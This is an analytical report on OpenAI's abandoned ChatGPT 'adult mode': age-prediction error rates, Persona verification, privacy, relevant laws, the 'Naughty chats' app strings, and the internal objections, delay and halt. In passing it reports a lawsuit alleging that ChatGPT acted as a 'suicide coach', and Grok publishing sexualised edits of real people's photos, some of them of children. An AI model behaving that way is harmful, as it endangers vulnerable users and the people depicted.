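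### The 12 percent figure

OpenAI published no error rate with the January release, and on its help page it says only that age prediction "is not perfect". The only public figure came from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. It put the weekly number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million. At that rate, millions of them could have reached erotic chats, as Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* pointed out. OpenAI replied that its algorithm met industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

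The figure almost certainly describes age prediction, since OpenAI's reply was about its prediction algorithm. It does not measure how many minors Persona would pass as adults. Secondhand accounts differ on the technology. Engadget attributed the errors to "age verification technology", which would mean that one teenager in eight was getting past a selfie or document check. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, called it age detection, and Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, called it age estimation.

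The figure is also undated. The Decoder says the system made this error "at times", which suggests that the rate varied, and OpenAI may have improved it since. These accounts don't give the share of adults whom the system took for minors. The first figure is hard to judge without the second, because a company can lower either error rate by raising the other.

Suppose, for example, that ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and 900 million adult users, and that OpenAI first sets the threshold so that the software misses 12 percent of minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of adults as minors. OpenAI then tightens the threshold until the software misses only 3 percent of minors but wrongly flags 15 percent of adults.

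| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12 million | 3 million |
| Adults treated as minors | 45 million | 135 million |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 34% | 58% |

The 100 million minors and the 12 percent come from the Journal's reporting. The number of adults and the other three rates are invented, so the real trade-off could be better or worse.

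In the example, the stricter threshold keeps 9 million more minors out of the adult version but also puts 90 million more adults in the under-18 version. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults affects many people. Under the stricter threshold, most people in the under-18 version would be adults. Each of these adults would have to show Persona their face or a document, or use the under-18 version for everything, including work unrelated to sex.

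This makes "industry standards" a weak answer. A standard error rate may be good enough for deciding who sees gory pictures but too high for erotica, and at ChatGPT's size it affects more teenagers than it would at almost any other company. But OpenAI is right that no threshold removes the problem, since even the hypothetical 3 percent would let 3 million minors through.

### Predicted adults and verified adults

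ChatGPT can therefore treat someone as an adult either because their behaviour did not look like a minor's (a predicted adult) or because they passed Persona's age check (a verified adult). OpenAI gives both groups the same product for most purposes, but the safety of an erotica setting depends heavily on which group is allowed to turn it on.

Suppose that 10 million of the 100 million minors try to get erotica, and that Persona wrongly passes one in twenty of those who attempt its check. Both numbers are invented. At the looser threshold, the software misclassifies 12 percent of the 10 million, or 1.2 million teenagers, as adults. If any predicted adult can turn the setting on, they get in without verifying their age. The other 8.8 million can try Persona, which passes 440,000 of them, bringing the total to 1.64 million. If everyone has to verify first, 500,000 get in.

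The second arrangement also affects only people who want erotica, because the verification step applies only to that setting. Tightening the prediction threshold burdens tens of millions of people, whatever they use ChatGPT for. Requiring proof of age therefore looks better for erotica on both counts, as long as Persona's check is reasonably accurate.

OpenAI had not built the system that way by January. The verification it described then was for adults whom the software had flagged as possible minors, so that they could regain adult access. A teenager whom the software had judged to be an adult would never be asked to verify. Even in November 2026, according to the help page, accounts that ChatGPT already considered adult had no option to verify in their age settings. To restrict erotica to verified adults, OpenAI would have had to add a check for hundreds of millions of people who had never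 needed one.

Statements by OpenAI's executives suggested different methods. Altman's phrase "verified adults" implies that users would have to prove their age. Simo wanted to improve age prediction before the launch, which makes most sense if OpenAI planned to rely on it for much of the work of sorting adults from minors, since its accuracy would matter far less if everyone had to verify their age. The "Naughty chats" text found in February included a line about age verification.

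Adults wrongly placed in the under-18 experience are also more likely to get the error corrected than teenagers whom ChatGPT takes for adults. The adults will notice and have a reason to complain, while the teenagers may never notice, or may be pleased if they do. In *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, OpenAI tells teenagers who learn that they are about to lose their protections too early to review their age category and, if the option is available, verify with Persona. Teenagers will only do this if they want to keep the restrictions.

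Verification establishes only who was in front of the camera on one occasion. An older brother can take the selfie, or a parent can verify an account that the whole family uses. Age prediction might later detect that the person typing seems to be 14, but OpenAI promises to stop predicting once an account has passed verification. This is good for privacy but removes a possible second check. For an erotica setting, OpenAI might have done better to keep both checks running, though it would then have had to tell verified adults that it was still looking for signs that a minor was using their account.

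### What a selfie can prove

How reliable verification is depends partly on the kind of proof. An identity document gives a date of birth, but a selfie alone gives only an estimate, which software makes from the user's face. A user verified by selfie has in effect passed a second age prediction, based on appearance instead of behaviour.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024. On a large collection of visa photographs, the best average error was 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years in the institute's test a decade earlier. The programs almost always made larger errors on women's faces than on men's. With an average error of about three years, software can easily take a 16-year-old for 19. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom is probably harder to judge than a visa photograph.

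Many British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification when selling alcohol. A face check can work the same way, by accepting only people who look comfortably older than 18 and asking the rest for a document. This keeps out most minors, and the inconvenience falls mainly on people in their late teens and early twenties. OpenAI does not explain on its help page whether Persona leaves such a margin, or how wide it is. If Persona accepts every face that looks 18 or over, a selfie check is poor at keeping out 17-year-olds, though still quite good at keeping out 13-year-olds.

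### Objections on privacy

OpenAI tried to limit the loss of privacy for adults that Altman had accepted in September. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of the check. OpenAI never receives either, only the user's date of birth or an estimate of their age.

These limits reduce the risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals over age. OpenAI sends people to Persona for almost the same purpose. Deleting documents after a week would leave far fewer for an attacker to steal, but users have to trust that Persona does so, and some documents will be on its systems at any moment.

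Someone who proves their age to turn on sexual chats reveals that they want them, which is more sensitive than wanting to leave the teenage version. Under OpenAI's arrangement, different companies would hold the identity document and the conversations, which is better than one company holding both. Some adults would still reasonably decide that access to erotica was not worth submitting a scan of their passport.

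Age prediction raises a separate complaint because it involves analysing everyone's behaviour, including that of people who will never ask for anything adult. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* objected to the word "prediction", arguing that it implied OpenAI had already analysed its users' data and probably knew how old they were, and so had been content until then to serve minors anything at all. That goes too far, because OpenAI could have had the data to estimate ages without having done so, and it already applied extra safeguards to users who gave an age under 18. The article's suggestion that the company could have started sooner is more convincing.

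Users can avoid having software profile their habits by verifying their age through Persona with a selfie or a document. This option generally does not appear in the settings of accounts already classed as adult. Users without it can only email OpenAI to object.

### The laws on age checks and companion chatbots

Several laws are relevant to a feature like adult mode, but they mostly concern pornographic images, pornographic websites or companion chatbots. Written erotica from a general-purpose chatbot doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

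Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services that publish pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, says face scans and matching a selfie to a photo ID can qualify, but a user's own statement of their age cannot. The requirement does not cover written erotica, so it would not have applied to adult mode under OpenAI's plan, reported by The Decoder, to allow only text at launch. It would have applied if OpenAI had added explicit pictures.

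About half of US states require pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025. It applies to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Even if adult mode proved popular, ChatGPT would probably stay well below a third because people use it for so much else.

OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age* says that users in certain locations must verify their age before they can continue using ChatGPT, to comply with the law. It names Italy, where Persona may ask for a selfie, a document or both. An Italian adult might therefore already have the proof of age that an erotica setting would need, while an American adult would usually have only an age prediction.

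California, where OpenAI is based, has done the most to regulate companion chatbots. Its SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from 'unregulated' AI chatbots*). It requires operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors that they are talking to an AI and should take breaks. Operators must also prevent their chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1119* (2026). People harmed by a violation can sue for damages, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

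The committee's summary makes SB 243 sound stricter on erotica than it is. The statute's duty covers visual material and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. A written love story between two invented characters does not clearly fall under either. The duty also applies only to users whom the operator knows to be minors, and the statute does not spell out whether predicting that a user is a minor counts as knowing. If it does, a company with an accurate prediction system might owe protection to more minors than a company that never tried to identify them.

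AB 1064, the bill that Newsom vetoed the day before Altman's promise, would have restricted adult mode much more. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms, including sexually explicit interactions. A company that knows its software classifies 12 percent of minors as adults can foresee that some of them will reach whatever adults can reach. DLA Piper reported that Newsom considered the prohibitions so broad that they might have kept children from using such chatbots at all. He promised to work with legislators on a successor to SB 243 in 2026.

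Another Californian law of October 2025 shifts some of the work of identifying minors to phones and app stores. Under AB 1043, which was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a parent setting up a child's device enters the child's age, and the device can then pass an age bracket to apps. The law does not require photo identification. Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores* lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that backed it. The age bracket could help ChatGPT recognise a child whose parent entered the age honestly, but it could not verify that a user is an adult, because it relies on what someone typed.

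By the summer of 2026 OpenAI supported a state requirement to determine users' ages. On 31 August O'Leary endorsed SB 1119, a California bill on chatbots and children. She said it would require companies to determine a user's age, submit to independent audits and protect young people from sexually exploitative content, among other things. The State Senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0. On 10 September Newsom signed a group of child-safety laws that included limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

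Determining a user's age does not necessarily require proof. OpenAI's software treats users as teenagers if it estimates that they are under 18, and O'Leary presented this approach as an example of what the bill was trying to achieve. The audit requirement could matter more if it led to the publication of error rates. Parents could then compare the current rate with the 12 percent reported by a newspaper.

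## The "Naughty chats" text of February 2026 and how it matched Altman's statements

Five weeks after OpenAI released age prediction, the technology site Android Authority found text in ChatGPT's Android app for an unreleased adults-only setting. It published the original report, *ChatGPT's 'Naughty chats' toggle is the first step towards its pornification*, on 26 February 2026. The site found the text through an APK teardown, which means unpacking an Android app's installation file to look for signs of unreleased features.

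### How an APK teardown works

The installation file, or APK, is essentially a compressed folder that holds the app's code, images and a table of strings, which are the pieces of text the app can display. Developers keep the text apart from the code so that translators can replace "Settings" with "Einstellungen" without changing the code. Anyone can open the file with free tools and read the table in plain English. The code is harder to follow because developers usually obscure it.

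An investigator finds new text by comparing the table with the one from an earlier version. Comparison software usually puts a plus sign before each line that appears only in the newer file. Android Authority printed its lines with plus signs, so the text had probably entered the app with version 1.2026.055 or shortly before. The last three digits seem to count the days of the year, which would date that version to 24 February, two days before the article.

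Code for unfinished features ends up in public apps because companies update their apps constantly and build large features piece by piece. Programmers hide the incomplete parts behind a feature flag, a switch that the app checks before it displays something. The company usually controls this switch from its own servers, so it can turn a feature on for its staff, then for one user in a hundred, then for everyone, without anyone installing a new version. If the company leaves the switch off, the feature's text may sit in the app for months without any customer seeing it.

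A teardown reveals less about a chatbot than about many other apps. A camera app's file may contain the code that blurs the background of a portrait, and a skilled investigator can sometimes switch it on and try it. But ChatGPT's language model is on OpenAI's servers, along with the system messages that could unlock erotica for a particular user. The Android app mostly sends what the user types and displays the reply. OpenAI could therefore ship a finished settings page for erotica while its model still refused to write any, and nobody could tell that from the app's file.

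Android Authority ended its article with a general caution that features predicted from work-in-progress code may never reach the public.

### The three strings

The text consists of a label, a description and a notice, thirty words in all:

- **Label:** "Naughty chats"
- **Description:** "This setting lets ChatGPT use spicier, adult-themed language, when you ask." A second sentence adds: "Available to users 18+ only."
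- **Notice:** "To help keep ChatGPT appropriate for everyone, some settings require age verification."

PinkNews quoted Altman as assuring users that they "won't get it unless you ask for it", which left open whether they would ask through a setting or in the conversation. The description implies both. The setting allows ChatGPT to write erotica, and it does so when the user asks. Someone who had turned the setting on and then asked about a tax return would get an ordinary answer.

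It is less clear how long a request would last. In a role play of two hundred messages, one request at the start might cover everything that followed, or ChatGPT might wait each time for the user to make the scene more explicit. This matters for anyone worried about emotional dependence, because a companion that makes sexual advances unprompted is quite different from one that only responds to them.

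The notice refers to "some settings" and does not mention "Naughty chats", so OpenAI may have written it for a page with several age-restricted options. The company had already told outside developers that it would support "mature" apps inside ChatGPT once it had suitable age checks, and a setting for those could have used the same notice. Still, the notice appeared alongside a setting for over-18s, which seems the most likely reason for adding it.

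The thirty-word text doesn't indicate whether the setting would be on by default, which countries or subscription plans would get it, or what ChatGPT would still refuse to write.

### What reporters read into the text

Android Authority wrote that there were "no direct clues" about how the setting would check ages, but "a good chance" that it would use age prediction, with a selfie check by Persona for adults whom the software had misjudged. It based this guess on the system OpenAI had released in January.

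The site was less careful about what the setting would do. It wrote that the strings "make clear" that the setting would remove some of ChatGPT's language and behavioural guardrails, but the description covers only language. A behavioural guardrail might stop ChatGPT from acting as a user's girlfriend, for example. OpenAI may have meant to loosen behavioural guardrails too, but nothing in the text supports this. The headline's word "toggle" is also a small inference, since a "setting" could be a menu with several levels.

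Other outlets went further the next day. Çıtak (2026), in *ChatGPT's adult mode to be called "Naughty Chats"*, described the feature as "strictly opt-in and disabled by default" and as requiring explicit consent. None of the three strings supports this. The word "lets" could describe a setting that is on or off by default, and none of the strings contains a request for consent.

Still, the setting was more likely to be off by default, because it required proof of age and could hardly be on for people who had not given it. It is less clear whether the app would have turned it on automatically after the age check or left that to the user.

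OpenAI has used an automatic change of this kind elsewhere. *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting with the opposite effect, which makes ChatGPT more cautious about sexual role play, gore and similar subjects. It is on by default for teenagers, who cannot turn it off themselves. When OpenAI identifies an account holder as an adult, the setting turns off automatically, and the adult can turn it back on. The default therefore depends on the account, and users cannot infer it from the setting's name.

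Whether "Naughty chats" was on by default would have mattered most on shared accounts. If it came on automatically after a father verified his age, his daughter could get explicit replies on the family tablet just by asking. She would face a small barrier if it stayed off, because she would have to find the setting first.

Çıtak also presented the guess about Persona as fact, writing that users not verified as adults would have to submit a selfie to get the adult features. TechBriefly wrote that the code "confirms" mandatory age verification. This claim is closer to the text, but TechBriefly ignored that the setting's name never appears in the notice.

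In a more misleading line, TechBriefly wrote that "OpenAI stated" the mode would not be activated unless a user requested it. A reader would naturally take this for the company's response to the discovery, but it paraphrases a reply Altman posted on X four months earlier, which was about erotica, not about activating a mode.

The two articles probably share a source other than Android Authority's report. They describe the "erotica-friendly mode" in nearly identical sentences, and Çıtak credits Android Authority with noting that nobody could activate the feature, but that remark is not in Android Authority's article. TechBriefly also names Ziff Davis, which sued OpenAI in April 2025, as the parent company of the site that made the discovery. Ziff Davis owns PCMag, so both writers may have reworked a PCMag article and copied its disclosure or its additions. Their agreement on a detail therefore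 adds little to what Android Authority published.

The headline on Çıtak's article treated "Naughty Chats" as adult mode's launch name. But companies often change labels before release, and this one may have applied to only part of the product. Android Authority's later article, *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026), described "Naughty chats" as a feature for the coming adult mode. If so, adult mode could have included other settings too, which would explain the plural in the notice.

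### The text and the plan, point by point

The table compares the strings with what Altman and OpenAI had said about the plan, and marks any details that became public only after the strings were found.

| Point | The plan | The text in the app | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | Erotica for "verified adults" | For users "18+ only" | Matches |
| Only on request | Users "won't get it unless you ask for it" | "when you ask" | Matches |
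| Proof of age | Implied by "verified" | "some settings require age verification" | Probably matches, but the notice does not name the setting |
| User-controlled setting | Not specified in October | "This setting lets ChatGPT…" | More specific than the plan |
| Kind of content | "Erotica" | "spicier, adult-themed language" | Weaker |
| Text, images or voice | Not specified in October; text only, according to reports in March 2026 | "language" | Fits text; no mention of images or voice |
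| Date | December 2025, later the first quarter of 2026 | None; in the app by late February | No mention; the December date had passed |

The age limit is the clearest match but the least informative, because any company adding sexual content to a general-purpose chatbot would restrict it to adults.

The words "when you ask" are better evidence that the setting came from Altman's plan, because OpenAI could easily have designed it differently. Elon Musk's company xAI, for instance, had given its chatbot Grok a sexualised anime character called Ani, as Nolan reported. Users who choose Ani get a flirtatious character. The description of "Naughty chats" is more restrained. In September, Altman had set the rule that ChatGPT should flirt little by default and more on request, and the description applies the same rule to "spicier" language. It also matches his October reply, as Android Authority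 pointed out.

The largest gap is between Altman's "erotica" and the text's "adult-themed language", which could mean swearing, innuendo, frank talk about sex or a fully explicit scene. "Erotica" is also imprecise. As Gizmodo pointed out, it has no technical or legal definition, and people use it for anything from old nude photographs to literary fiction.

OpenAI's existing rules help narrow down what "Naughty chats" meant. ChatGPT could already swear on request and write love stories that stopped short of explicit sex, and it made little sense to require proof of age for things any adult user could already get. If the age check applied to "Naughty chats", as it probably did, the setting must have allowed something OpenAI still prohibited, most likely explicit sexual writing.

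The vocabulary also suggests a milder product. Readers of romance novels use "spice" for the amount of explicit sex in a book. In March, after a Wall Street Journal report on the plan, Futurism wrote that OpenAI was presenting the feature as a way to generate the kind of thing found in romance novels. The mild wording is weak evidence, though, because a company putting such a feature into a mass-market app has good reason to describe it coyly.

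But OpenAI may also have scaled the plan back between October and February, perhaps to suggestive writing that went somewhat beyond what the old rule allowed but stopped short of what most people would call erotica. The strings don't show whether this happened, because the difference would be in the instructions given to the model.

The milder version might have been enough for some users. DreamGen, a company that offers AI role play, read several hundred comments about the coming feature for its blog post *Is ChatGPT Going NSFW?* and found few people eager for erotic role play. The most enthusiastic were creative writers frustrated by ChatGPT's refusals. DreamGen has a commercial reason to say so, since it would like people who want erotica to look beyond ChatGPT, but its impression agrees with the complaints that writers had been posting on OpenAI's forum.

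The word "language" is consistent with a text-only product but does not establish one, because ChatGPT can also speak, and an explicit scene read aloud would also be adult-themed language. The word does suggest that images are excluded, since people would not normally call a picture "language". Engadget relayed a report that adult mode would not produce pornographic audio, images or video, which ruled out audio and made the exclusion of images explicit.

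The text was in the app about eight weeks after the end of December, the month Altman had named. If the plus signs mean that the lines were new, OpenAI had not put this wording into its Android app by the original date. That fits the postponement Simo had announced, although the company may have added similar text to its website or iPhone app earlier. Simo's new deadline was less than five weeks away, and Android Authority told readers they probably would not have to wait long to learn more, but eleven days later the site reported another delay.

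### Did "verified" and "age verification" mean the same check?

Altman promised erotica to "verified adults", and the notice refers to "age verification". On its help page, OpenAI uses "verification" only for Persona's check of a selfie or identity document, not for age prediction, which estimates age from a user's habits. If the notice uses the word the same way, age prediction would not be enough.

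Altman may have been using "verified" more loosely. OpenAI's statement to Nolan in October suggested that adults would have to prove their age only in doubtful cases. By December, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s adult mode is coming* had reported that AI would infer users' ages before giving them access to mature content. A "verified adult" might then have been anyone OpenAI's system treated as an adult.

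The word "require" in the notice seems to support the stricter meaning. But a string table does not show who will see a string. The app determines that when it runs, and the system would be quite different depending on who sees the notice.

The notice's twelve words would fit two different systems. OpenAI might have intended to show the notice to everyone who opened the setting. A 45-year-old nurse whom the software had correctly classed as an adult would then have to send Persona a selfie before she could turn the setting on, even though ChatGPT already treated her as an adult for everything else. Or OpenAI might have intended the notice only for accounts it had placed in the under-18 version. The nurse could then turn the setting on at once, while a colleague whom the software had mistaken for a teenager would see the notice.

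OpenAI had at least part of what it needed to check everyone's age. When adult mode was still due in the first quarter, IT Brief UK reported that users could choose to verify their age before the software flagged them. If adults generally had that option, the app could have sent the nurse to an existing page. By late 2026, accounts already classed as adult did not see the option, so OpenAI may have narrowed it later, or IT Brief UK may have overstated its availability.

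The two terms therefore probably refer to the same kind of check. It is still unknown whether every adult would have had to pass it.

### Promises that left no trace in the text

The strings do not mention the conditions Altman set on 15 October, which were a ban on harming others and different treatment for users in crisis. They also do not reflect his promise, quoted by Futurism, that the company would try to help users achieve their long-term goals without being paternalistic. OpenAI separately told Nolan that it would keep its boundaries against harmful uses such as deepfakes.

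This absence is weak evidence that OpenAI had dropped anything. A settings page doesn't need to mention a ban on sexual deepfakes, which belongs in the model's training and OpenAI's usage rules. The safeguards for people in crisis would also run mostly on OpenAI's servers. There is also no way to know whether the three lines Android Authority chose to print were the only relevant ones in the file.

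Some of these promises might eventually have needed their own text, though. For example, a verified adult who already uses the setting might begin to write as if in a manic episode. If OpenAI suspended the setting, the user would find it greyed out, and the app would have to explain why or give some other reason. If OpenAI left the setting on and relied on the model to change its tone, no new text would be needed. The three strings are consistent with either approach.

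In October, some people who replied to Altman wanted to know how OpenAI defined a mental-health crisis, according to Kanchwala (2025) in *'We Are Not The Elected Moral Police Of The World'*. The text found in February did not answer this question. It said that the setting depended on age but gave no sign that it might also depend on the user's state of mind, although Altman had told Cowen that his principle applied to "adults of sound mind".

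### "Citron mode" and OpenAI's silence

DreamGen reproduced a screenshot showing another trace of the project, the names "CitronMode" and "CitronOnly" in the code of ChatGPT's interface. It did not say who found the names or when. It repeated the theory that "CitronMode" stood for adult content and "CitronOnly" for the age restriction.

This would be very weak evidence on its own. The post is from a company's marketing blog, and it gives ChatGPT's error rate as around 50 percent without citing a source or defining the error. But in late March, after the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was halting the project, the news agency AFP reported that the company's internal name for the feature was "Citron mode" (carried by The Star as *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). That makes DreamGen's reading of "CitronMode" very plausible. The post describes adult mode as still on its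 way and does not mention the halt, so it probably predates press reports of the name.

Customers have no use for a Citron name like "CitronMode", so its presence in the interface code suggests that programmers had begun to connect the feature to the app as well as write wording for it, which the "Naughty chats" text alone does not show. However, nobody has published a file containing both a Citron name and the "Naughty chats" text, so the link between them rests on their shared subject. The meaning of "CitronOnly" is still a guess.

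OpenAI does not seem to have commented on the strings, and Android Authority included no response from the company. In remarks quoted by Android Authority, the spokesperson who confirmed the delay in early March referred to "adult mode" and did not mention "Naughty chats". When AFP asked about the halt at the end of the month, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add", according to The Star. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have disputed the text either, and a specific claim about a public file is easy to check, so there is little reason to doubt that the strings were real.

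### How much the find proved

The discovery shows that by late February someone at OpenAI had written wording for an adult setting and the company had shipped it in a public version of the app. Altman had made his promise four months earlier and the date he gave had passed, so an outsider could reasonably have wondered whether OpenAI had quietly dropped the idea. The newly added text made that much less likely.

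The "Naughty chats" text was much weaker evidence that a launch was near. A company about to release the feature in March would have had such text in its app, but so might one that changed its mind that month, since it would have kept preparing until then.

Finding the text should have changed a reader's expectations only a little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the reader had put the chance of a launch by the end of March at 60 percent. If the text had a 90 percent chance of being in the app by late February given a launch, and a 50 percent chance given no launch, the reader should raise the estimate to about 73 percent. If the chance given no launch were 80 percent instead, the estimate should rise only to about 63 percent.

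The strings were not evidence that OpenAI had a model ready to write erotica, since writing thirty words for a settings page is much easier than retraining a model to produce it. In early 2026, DreamGen tested the public version of ChatGPT with a flirtatious scene at a wedding party. The model played along at first, then refused to go further, and refused again on a second attempt. This shows only what ordinary users got, since OpenAI could have been testing another model privately. But Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) later relayed a report that the company had struggled to train its models on sexual content because it had previously trained them to avoid it.

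OpenAI may also not have decided to launch the feature. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, the company had delayed it while debating whether to release it. Staff can prepare a settings page and ship it behind a feature flag before executives make that decision.

Even in a released feature, the text on the screen can differ from what the service offers. In late 2026 OpenAI warned on its help page that a fault in its mobile apps was showing the "Verify age" option to people whose accounts could not use it. The "Naughty chats" text was even weaker evidence of an available feature, since OpenAI had not announced the setting. Four weeks after the text was found, the company put adult mode on hold indefinitely.

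## The objections, the delay and the indefinite halt, January to March 2026

By the time Android Authority published the "Naughty chats" text on 26 February, people inside and around OpenAI had been arguing against adult mode for months. The public learned of this mainly through reports in the Wall Street Journal in February and March and the Financial Times in late March, based mostly on unnamed sources.

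### The advisers' warning in January

On 14 October 2025, the day Altman promised erotica, OpenAI introduced a panel of outside specialists for questions like this one. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) said the members, who included psychologists and specialists in how people use technology, would advise the company and help define healthy interactions with AI. They had no veto, and OpenAI wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

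The council had held its first session with OpenAI's staff the week before, so the company could have asked the council's members about erotica in advance, but no report suggests that it did. According to The Decoder, Altman had not warned his employees either, and his post caused frustration among them, partly because it came hours after OpenAI introduced the council.

In January 2026 OpenAI told the council that it was pressing ahead despite the members' concerns. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) quoted the Journal's sources as saying that the members were "unanimous—and furious". The Decoder wrote that the council had "voted" against adult mode, but later in the article said only that the members had pushed back. Engadget, summarising the same Journal report, said that eight experts were unanimous in their warning and mentioned no vote. The safest reading is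 that every member objected but there was no formal vote.

The members argued that erotica could lead users to develop an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and that minors would almost certainly find ways to reach it.

One member, citing the worry about dependence and the deaths of people who had become attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The warning rested on a prediction that sexual intimacy would deepen users' trust in the chatbot and make those in crisis more likely to follow dangerous suggestions from it. The phrase soon appeared in headlines.

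The lawsuits against OpenAI already alleged something similar without a sexual element. In one, which Android Authority quoted, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT became a user's friend and confidant, then an "unlicensed therapist", and by late 2025 a "frighteningly effective suicide coach". This is one side's account of one death, but if it is accurate, a strong attachment can be dangerous without any sexual content. Nobody outside OpenAI had used the erotica feature, so any prediction that it would make such attachments stronger or more common was a guess.

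The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees had also warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the loss of real friendships and romances. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* reports that an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that ChatGPT would encourage users of adult mode to seek relationships in the real world. This answers the last worry in principle, but a chatbot playing a lover would have to break character to give that advice, and a user enjoying the story would have good reason to skip it.

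### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, was one of the plan's critics inside the company. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence, according to the Journal's report, which The Currency carried. The company told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false".

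The report appeared on 10 February. According to Ropek's (2026) summary in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot's "adult mode" reportedly fired*, Beiermeister and others had raised concerns about how the feature might affect certain users. OpenAI said that she had made "valuable contributions" and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* added that she had founded a mentorship group for women at OpenAI, and that the advisory council had apparently asked the company to reconsider the release. The council's opposition was therefore public, at least in outline, two weeks before the "Naughty chats" text.

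No published evidence settles why OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, so neither the accusation against her nor the suspected retaliation should be treated as established. The timing looks suspicious because the launch was due that quarter, but any opponent of adult mode who left OpenAI that winter would have attracted the same suspicion. OpenAI has an obvious interest in denying that her opposition led to her dismissal, as Beiermeister does in denying the accusation.

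### The delay of early March

In early March OpenAI announced that adult mode would miss its second deadline. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* reported that a spokesperson had told the journalist Alex Heath the company was "pushing out the launch" to focus on work that was a higher priority for more users. That work included making ChatGPT more intelligent, more personalised and "more proactive", and improving its personality.

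OpenAI gave Axios the same explanation and said it still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. The company gave no new date.

Android Authority accepted the explanation on 9 March, writing that the team did not seem to have hit any roadblocks and was just shifting priorities. But The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back 'Adult Mode' Rollout* reports that Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo in December telling them to put the core of ChatGPT first through the end of March. In the same month, Simo promised adult mode for the first quarter. OpenAI evidently thought then that it could do both, so its priorities alone do not explain the March delay. The second half of the statement, about getting the experience right, hinted at another reason.

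Some of the work that OpenAI put ahead of erotica was also relevant to the council's first argument. A chatbot that has a more appealing personality, remembers more about its user and starts conversations itself might well encourage attachment, and people might come to depend on it. However, OpenAI did not say what "proactive" meant, and it could be something as minor as appointment reminders.

About a week later, the Journal reported that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. But according to Tangermann, it also reported that OpenAI was aiming to launch in about a month.

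### "Smut rather than pornography"

The same Journal report gave the first detailed description of the product. Adult mode would offer written sexual conversations, but at launch ChatGPT would not produce erotic images, voice or video. An OpenAI spokesperson called this smut rather than pornography, a clearer distinction than the company had offered in 2024. The distinction seems to depend on the medium, since "smut" is written, however explicit it is. The spokesperson apparently did not say how explicit the conversations would be.

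Limiting the erotica to text could keep ChatGPT outside the British age-check rules on pornographic images, as Weatherbed (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic*. It also kept OpenAI out of the worst trouble a competitor was then facing.

That competitor was xAI, the maker of Grok. From late December 2025, many people on Musk's social network X posted photographs of women and asked Grok to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok published the altered pictures in reply. Some of the people in the photographs were children. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for a time in January, and regulators in several other countries opened investigations. In mid-March, three teenagers sued xAI over sexual images made from pictures of them.

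xAI was nevertheless still going in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Grok offered "spicy" companions with a visible body, and in March Musk said its image and video generator could produce anything "allowed in an R-rated movie", Weatherbed reported. Altman had used the same comparison in October to explain where he wanted ChatGPT's limits. The two companies could share the standard and still build very different products, because a film studio hires consenting adult actors and an image generator can start from a stranger's holiday photograph.

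A text-only ChatGPT cannot alter a photograph to make someone appear naked. A user could still ask it for an explicit story about a real classmate or colleague. Such requests would need their own rule, though readers would be less likely to mistake a story for fact.

The limit does much less to reduce emotional dependence. The people who mourned GPT-4o in August 2025 had become attached to it mainly through what it wrote and how. Leaving out an erotic voice may help a little, since a voice makes a companion seem more present.

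### Allowing erotica and blocking abuse

OpenAI was struggling to lift its restrictions on sexual content while still blocking scenes of non-consensual sex and child sexual abuse, according to the Journal's sources. Training a model to follow that distinction was harder than stating it in a sentence of the Model Spec.

The old boundary was comparatively simple to teach. ChatGPT could write about attraction but had to stop before the scene became explicit, and explicit passages are easy to recognise from their vocabulary. Once OpenAI allows explicit passages, the model has to judge their context, including how old the characters are, whether they are related, and whether both of them want what is happening. Two scenes may have almost the same wording and differ only in a detail from much earlier in the conversation. A character may agree in the tenth message and say no in the fortieth, or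 a user may only hint at a character's age.

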